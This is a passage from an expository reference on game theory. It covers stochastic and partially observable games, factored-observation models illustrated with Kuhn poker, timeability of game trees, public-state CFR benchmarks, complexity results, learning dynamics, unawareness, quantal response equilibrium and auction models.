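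3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ),

which means γ must be at least 1/2. With a known last week, the threat fails, because both shops will go low in that week whatever happens before it, and so have nothing to lose in the week before.

This arrangement requires each shop to see the other's prices. If each shop gets only a private, unreliable signal, it also has to guess what the other has seen. Garrido-Merchán lists this as the hard case.

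Lloyd Shapley's stochastic game (1953), also known as a Markov game, adds a state that everyone sees. The players' moves determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Suppose two players play matching pennies, but play ends if both coins show heads. After any other result, they move on to a stage worth 1 unit to player 1. Including the value of that stage, player 1 gets 1 from two heads, 2 from two tails and 0 from a mismatch. Both players should show heads two times in three instead of half the time, and the game is worth 2/3 to player 1.

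In general, the value V of a state s satisfies

V(s) = val[r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)],

where a and b are the players' moves, r is player 1's immediate payoff, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and val is the value of the resulting table. Shapley proved that two-player zero-sum games of this kind have exactly one solution, and that the players' best strategies depend only on the current state. A computer can start with any guess for V and apply the formula repeatedly, which shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ each time. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size.

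If the players' interests are only partly opposed, one stage may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so val has no clear meaning. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) shows that finding an equilibrium in which each player's move depends only on the state is in the same class of hard problems as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table, even when the players take turns.

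### When players see different things

A stochastic game doesn't suit poker because it lets players see the full state, which would include both players' cards. A partially observable stochastic game instead gives each player a private observation after every move. It can represent turn-taking by having the waiting player do nothing, just as a game tree can represent simultaneous moves by hiding the first player's move from the second.

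With two actions and two possible observations per round, a player has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories after ten rounds. A tree has to include them all, while the list of states, actions and observations does not grow.

The short description is harder to reason with. Someone acting alone can summarize the past as a probability for each state, but with two players, each also has to consider what the other has seen. This is a problem even when the players share a goal, as in a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

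Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers and two doors, one of which hides a victim. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and each must choose a door without consulting the other. They score 10 if both choose correctly, −10 if both choose wrongly, and a penalty p if they split up. If both follow their signals, they average

0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 + 0.32p = 6 + 0.32p.

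If both players always go to the same fixed door, they average 0. If they follow their signals, they average 5.36 when p = −2 but −0.4 when p = −20, so in the second case they do better to ignore their signals and go to the fixed door. A coordinator who saw both signals could average 6 in either case.

### Kuhn poker in states and observations

*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) proposes the factored-observation stochastic game, which separates what everyone sees from what only one player sees, and illustrates it with Kuhn poker. Here is the hand from the beginning of this reference, with player 1 calling at the end.

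| Event | New state | Private observations | Public observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance deals | queen, jack, no bets yet | player 1: queen; player 2: jack | the deal is over |
| Player 1 checks | queen, jack, check | none | check |
| Player 2 bets | queen, jack, check, bet | none | bet |
| Player 1 calls | the hand is over | none | call, and both cards |

The model also defines who acts in each state, which actions are legal, and what each player gains or loses at each step. Here, player 1 wins 2 at the last step and player 2 loses 2.

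A player's information is the record of their private observations, the public observations and their own actions. Someone who sees only the public observations can be at nine different points between the deal and the showdown. Each point could follow any of six deals, so the full tree has 54 positions in that stretch. Schmid points out that each player's view also forms a tree, because players forget nothing.

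You can recover the game tree by listing every possible sequence of states and actions and grouping the sequences that leave a player with the same record. Kovařík and colleagues call this unrolling. They proved that it always produces a timeable tree with perfect recall, and that every such tree comes from some factored-observation game. The tree has perfect recall because each player's record includes everything that player has seen and done.

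### Games that a clock would spoil

*Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) describes a game that has perfect recall but nobody can run as written. A coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether they went first, and wins 1 if right. In the tree, neither player can tell the two cases apart, so every strategy wins half the time.

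Suppose there is a clock in the room. If the first question comes at one o'clock and the second at two, both players always guess correctly. To hide the order, each player's question would have to come at the same time for heads as for tails. That is impossible, because player 1 must be asked before player 2 if the coin shows heads and after player 2 if it shows tails.

A tree is timeable if we can give every position a time so that each position comes at least one unit after the one before it, and all positions in an information set share the same time. We can test this quickly by merging each information set into one point, keeping the arrows between points, and looking for a loop, which would mean the tree is not timeable. The coin game has a loop because arrows run from player 1's point to player 2's and back. Kuhn poker has no loop because every move is public, so the arrows only lead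 forward.

Letting both players guess at once would fix the coin game, but not a version in which the second player gets a turn only if the first guessed right. Random timing helps more. If the organizer picks the starting time at random from 100 possible hours and asks the second question an hour after the first, neither player learns anything from the clock 98% of the time. Jakobsen and colleagues proved that such an approximation exists for every game. For some games, however, the time required grows like a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, which makes the approximation impractical.

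Factored-observation games are always timeable because every player receives an observation at every step and can count the steps. Kovařík and colleagues think little is lost by this restriction, since no one can stop real people from noticing time pass.

### What the classical tree leaves out

The classical game tree has information sets only for the player about to act, so the tree for Kuhn poker is the same whether player 2 looks at their card before or after player 1 opens. When player 2 looks makes no difference to the equilibria, but it matters to programs that search during play, because they divide a game according to what everyone can see.

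Information is public if everyone receives it in a way that makes it obvious that everyone else did too, like a card placed face up. Information that everyone knows isn't necessarily public. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, a traveller knows that a friend would happily pick them up at the airport, and the friend knows the traveller would be glad. Unless they have talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi.

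Kovařík and colleagues give two games with different public information and the same classical tree, so no procedure can always recover the public information from the tree alone. They also show that the best existing reconstruction produces five successive public states for a limit hold'em hand in which both players make only the default bets. One would expect 12, and the five don't line up with the betting rounds.

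Poker programs avoided the problem because their programmers built in facts about cards and dealing. A small change to the game tree solves it more generally. Adding information sets for players who are waiting to act, and another grouping for public information, gives a search program everything it needs.

### When only the deal is private

In hold'em, players receive all their private information in the deal. *Revisiting Game Representations* (Kovařík, Milec and colleagues, 2021) defines a sequential Bayesian game as one where nobody receives private information after the start, every action is public, and the legal actions depend only on public information.

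Any game can be rewritten so that every move is public and the only private information is dealt at the start, but the rewritten game may be much larger. Suppose player 1 must secretly choose heads or tails before player 2 guesses. The dealer can first give player 1 a random secret code that assigns X to one side of the coin and Y to the other. Player 1 then announces the coded choice, and player 2 learns nothing from it. A long game would need a code for every hidden move, and so an enormous number of possible starting types. In poker, the bets are already public, so the starting types only need to cover the players' private cards.

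Ordinary counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) visits every position in the game tree. In a game like poker, a program can instead go from one public state to the next and update all the possible hands together, with exactly the same result. Kovařík, Milec and colleagues ran each version for 1,000 iterations on one processor thread. Their test game, the last betting round of a no-limit hold'em hand, had 61 million positions.

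| Version of CFR | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| By position, tree kept in memory | 5.48 hours | 22 GB |
| By position, tree rebuilt as needed | 25.75 hours | 292 MB |
| By public state | 2.89 minutes | 736 MB |
| By public state, with a poker shortcut | 1.42 minutes | 526 MB |

The shortcut works because a player at a showdown only needs the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker. A program can go through the hands in order of strength and update that probability instead of recalculating it for each hand.

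The speedup seems to come from the method rather than better code, since the public-state version also made about 100 times fewer updates. The claim about memory is weaker, because the slowest version used the least memory. Kovařík, Milec and colleagues note that researchers have tested CFR mostly on poker and liar's dice, both of which suit the faster version. They expect both versions to be slow in games such as blind chess, where little information is public.

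### How hard partial observation makes a game

Complexity results for these models measure a game's size by its list of states, moves and observations. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the players can reach a given average payoff within a limited number of steps.

| Who is playing | Complexity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One person who sees the state | P | solvable in polynomial time |
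| One person with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | solvable with polynomial memory, but perhaps exponential time |
| Two or more partners with separate observations | NEXP-complete | a proposed solution can take exponential time just to check |
| Two competing teams of at least two | NEXP^NP-complete | the same, with the added power to solve NP problems instantly |

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved the result for partners in 2002, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Their proof doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture like P ≠ NP, so we know no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the general problem. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified easier cases. Some can be solved in polynomial time, such as certain tasks where the partners pursue a goal and don't affect each other's situation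 or observations. Letting the partners communicate didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class the paper considered.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove the result for competing teams in *Competition adds complexity*. Their algorithm guesses one team's plans and then checks whether the other team has a reply that defeats them, because the plans must now succeed against every reply. In *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Allen extends the result to teams of any size, under one definition of rational competition.

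These results don't settle how hard two-player poker is, because Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove hardness only for teams of at least two, in a model where players can't randomize. The results also don't conflict with the fast methods for two-player zero-sum trees. Those methods run in time polynomial in the size of the tree, which may already be exponentially larger than the list of states.

### Rules nobody has written down

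All these models assume that the players know the rules, start from the same probabilities, know every available move and play an equilibrium. Harsanyi's opening lottery can represent uncertainty about the rules if someone can list the possibilities. Otherwise the players have to learn by playing.

For zero-sum stochastic games, Michael Littman's minimax-Q algorithm (1994) estimates Shapley's values from experience instead of calculating them from known probabilities. It needs a lot of play, and it is guaranteed to converge only when the game is zero-sum and every player can see the state.

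Learning can go wrong even when players share a payoff. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two partners each choose A, B or C. They get 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and 4 if both choose C. They lose 20 if one chooses A and the other B, and get 0 for any other mismatch. While one partner is still experimenting at random, the other averages −10/3 from A, −14/3 from B and 4/3 from C. Both therefore learn to choose C and get 4 instead of 10.

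### Players who start from different beliefs

Outside card games, there is often no real lottery to give players a common prior, meaning the same starting probabilities.

Giving each player their own prior instead can destroy the zero-sum property. Suppose two people bet 1 unit on a coin. One thinks heads has a 60% chance, and the other thinks tails does. Each expects to gain 0.2 units on average, although one person's gain is always the other's loss. Neither the minimax theorem nor a single value like −1/18 applies to the payoffs they expect. Different priors can also explain almost any behaviour, so a modeller who chooses them freely predicts very little.

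Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi's interactive POMDP (2005) gives each player beliefs about the state and about how the other player thinks, including the other player's own beliefs. Modellers have to cut off these nested beliefs at a fixed depth, and a player modelled at that depth can't represent an opponent who reasons just as deeply. According to Garrido-Merchán, solving the cut-off version is still at least as hard as solving the one-player problem with partial observations.

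### Moves a player hasn't thought of

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker doesn't realize that player 2 may bet after a check, and thinks a check leads straight to a showdown, as in von Neumann's poker. Under those rules, player 1 should bet every king and one jack in three, and would win 1/18 of a unit per hand.

In the real game, player 1's check shows that player 1 doesn't have a king. When player 2 bets, player 1 has no instruction to follow, because the plan covered only the game player 1 had in mind. If player 1 always folds to that bet, player 2 can win 5/18 per hand. If player 1 calls with queens and folds jacks, player 2 can still win 1/9.

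Yossi Feinberg, Joseph Halpern, Leandro Rêgo and others developed games with unawareness, which replace the single game tree with several. Each tree represents the game as some player sees it, and an unexpected move can shift a player to a larger tree. The modeller must specify what each player thinks the game is and what each player thinks the others think it is.

Equilibrium is also harder to justify when players can discover new moves during play. People might reach an equilibrium through experience or by reasoning about a game they know, but someone who has just discovered a new move has had no chance to do either. Some theorists therefore require only that each player choose a best reply to some reasonable belief about the others, which usually leaves many possible outcomes.

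### Opponents who don't play an equilibrium

A cautious player in a two-player zero-sum game doesn't need to assume that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. The assumption matters more when a player wants to win as much as possible, or when the game has more players or isn't zero-sum.

In Kuhn poker, player 1 can gain by abandoning the equilibrium, but risks losing more. Against a player 2 who never bluffs, player 1 can win 1/18 per hand instead of losing 1/18 by making the same moves as the unaware player 1 who always folds. If player 2 catches on and starts bluffing, player 1 loses 5/18 per hand. Player 1 is therefore risking an extra loss of 2/9 per hand for a gain of 1/9.

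Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to predict what people will do. In this model, players choose better actions more often, but not always, and expect others to do the same. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λ × payoff), where λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff.

Suppose player 1 has a queen and faces a bet from a player 2 who bluffs with half of all jacks. Calling loses 2/3 on average, while folding loses 1. A perfect player always calls, but a player with λ = 3 calls with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73% of the time. The modeller has to estimate λ from data, and an estimate from one game may not suit another.

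### When a static model is enough

A static model is the right choice, and the simpler one, if nothing players could learn between their choices would change what they do. Kovařík, Milec and colleagues compare the two forms of rock-paper-scissors, a table with nine cells and a tree with 13 positions and two information sets. For Kuhn poker, the tree is the simpler of the two.

A static model can solve a sealed-bid auction without a game tree. Suppose there are two bidders, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder's valuation is private and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the other bidder always bids half their valuation, a bid of b wins with probability 2b. A bidder with valuation v then has an expected profit of 2b(v − b), which is highest at b = v/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their valuations.

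William Vickrey showed in 1961 that when the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, bidders can do no better than to bid their full valuation, whatever the others bid. Some ascending auctions reduce to this static model. If each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, they should stay in until the price reaches that amount, and they learn nothing useful from seeing others drop out.

An auction for an oil field is different because the oil is worth about the same to everyone, and each bidder has only an estimate of how much there is. When one bidder drops out early, the others learn that its estimate was low and should lower their own. The static model can also fail for sealed bids if the same companies bid against each other every month and the results are published. Each bid may then reveal something about a company's costs that its rivals can use the next time.
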